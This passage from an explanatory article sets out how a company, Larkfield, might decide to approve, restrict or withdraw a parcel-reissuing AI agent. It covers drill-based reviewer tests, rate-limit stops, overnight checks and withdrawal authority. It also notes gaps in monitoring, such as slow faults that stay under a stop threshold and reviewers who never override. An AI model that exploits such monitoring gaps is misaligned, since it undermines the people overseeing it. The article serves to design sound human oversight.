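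The framework then requires a record of the decision to approve, restrict or refuse the system. The record includes unfavourable results, the controls that must keep working, the exact system the approval covers, and the events that would reopen the decision. For Larkfield, the record might read: "The reissue agent may run at night while one reviewer handles no more than 10 alerts an hour. A new model or a combined success rate below 87.5 per cent reopens this decision." If a supplier offers its own drill results, Larkfield can rely on them only if the agent, permissions and way of working in those drills are similar enough to Larkfield's.

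Ghanem has a similar list of conditions for effective review, each with a measurement. The measurements include how many planted faults reviewers catch without help, whether they have enough time for each decision, and how long a stop takes in an exercise. If a reviewer never overrides a system known to make mistakes, Ghanem takes that as a sign that no real review is taking place.

Neither proposal sets a pass mark for reviewers. Ghanem leaves thresholds to the person accountable for the system. Burugupalli and colleagues give a formula for overall risk, which multiplies a score for the agent's autonomy by factors for reversibility, transparency and the effect on patients. But they chose the factors for illustration, and when they tried a narrower range of values, three of their four example systems dropped into a lower risk category. A company can use the score to help decide how thoroughly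 to test, but it still needs a target based on the harm from missed errors.

### If the desk never reaches the target

Suppose Larkfield's monitoring desk has had three attempts, with improvements in between, and its combined success rate is still about 65 per cent. Larkfield can then narrow the agent's powers, add safeguards or withdraw it, but lowering the target would not reduce the harm.

Narrowing its powers could mean an automatic stop after 20 reissues in an hour, twice the usual number. The Friday fault would then produce at most 20 wrong orders instead of 60, and cost £800 instead of £2,400. With ten such faults a year, the most Larkfield could lose would fall from £24,000 to £8,000, even if no reviewer noticed anything. A fault that produced 19 wrong orders an hour would not trigger the stop, so Larkfield would still need someone to watch for slow faults.

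The remaining £8,000 is above the acceptable loss of £3,000, so Larkfield could also hold reissued parcels overnight for the day staff to check. If they caught two thirds of the parcels reissued by mistake, the loss would fall to about £2,700. Larkfield would then meet its limit for these faults without relying on the night reviewer, but customers whose parcels really were lost would wait longer. It would have to test the day staff as well, because they might miss the same faults as the reviewer.

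Making every reissue wait for approval could overload the desk. The agent normally sends 10 an hour. At the approval desk's pace of two minutes 24 seconds each, that would add 24 minutes of work to an hour in which the monitoring reviewer is already busy for 50 minutes. Ghanem warns against this kind of change when people don't have time for a proper review. Larkfield would need a second reviewer, and a new drill to check that both reviewers were examining each reissue before approving it.

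If the harm is serious and irreversible and no other safeguard is reliable enough, Larkfield should withdraw the agent from that task. The agent could still suggest actions, provided that staff check them and carry them out themselves. Larkfield also needs enough people who can do the work by hand, or managers will be tempted to switch the agent back on during the first busy week. One named manager should have the authority to withdraw the agent, and Larkfield should decide before the first drill how many failures will lead to withdrawal.
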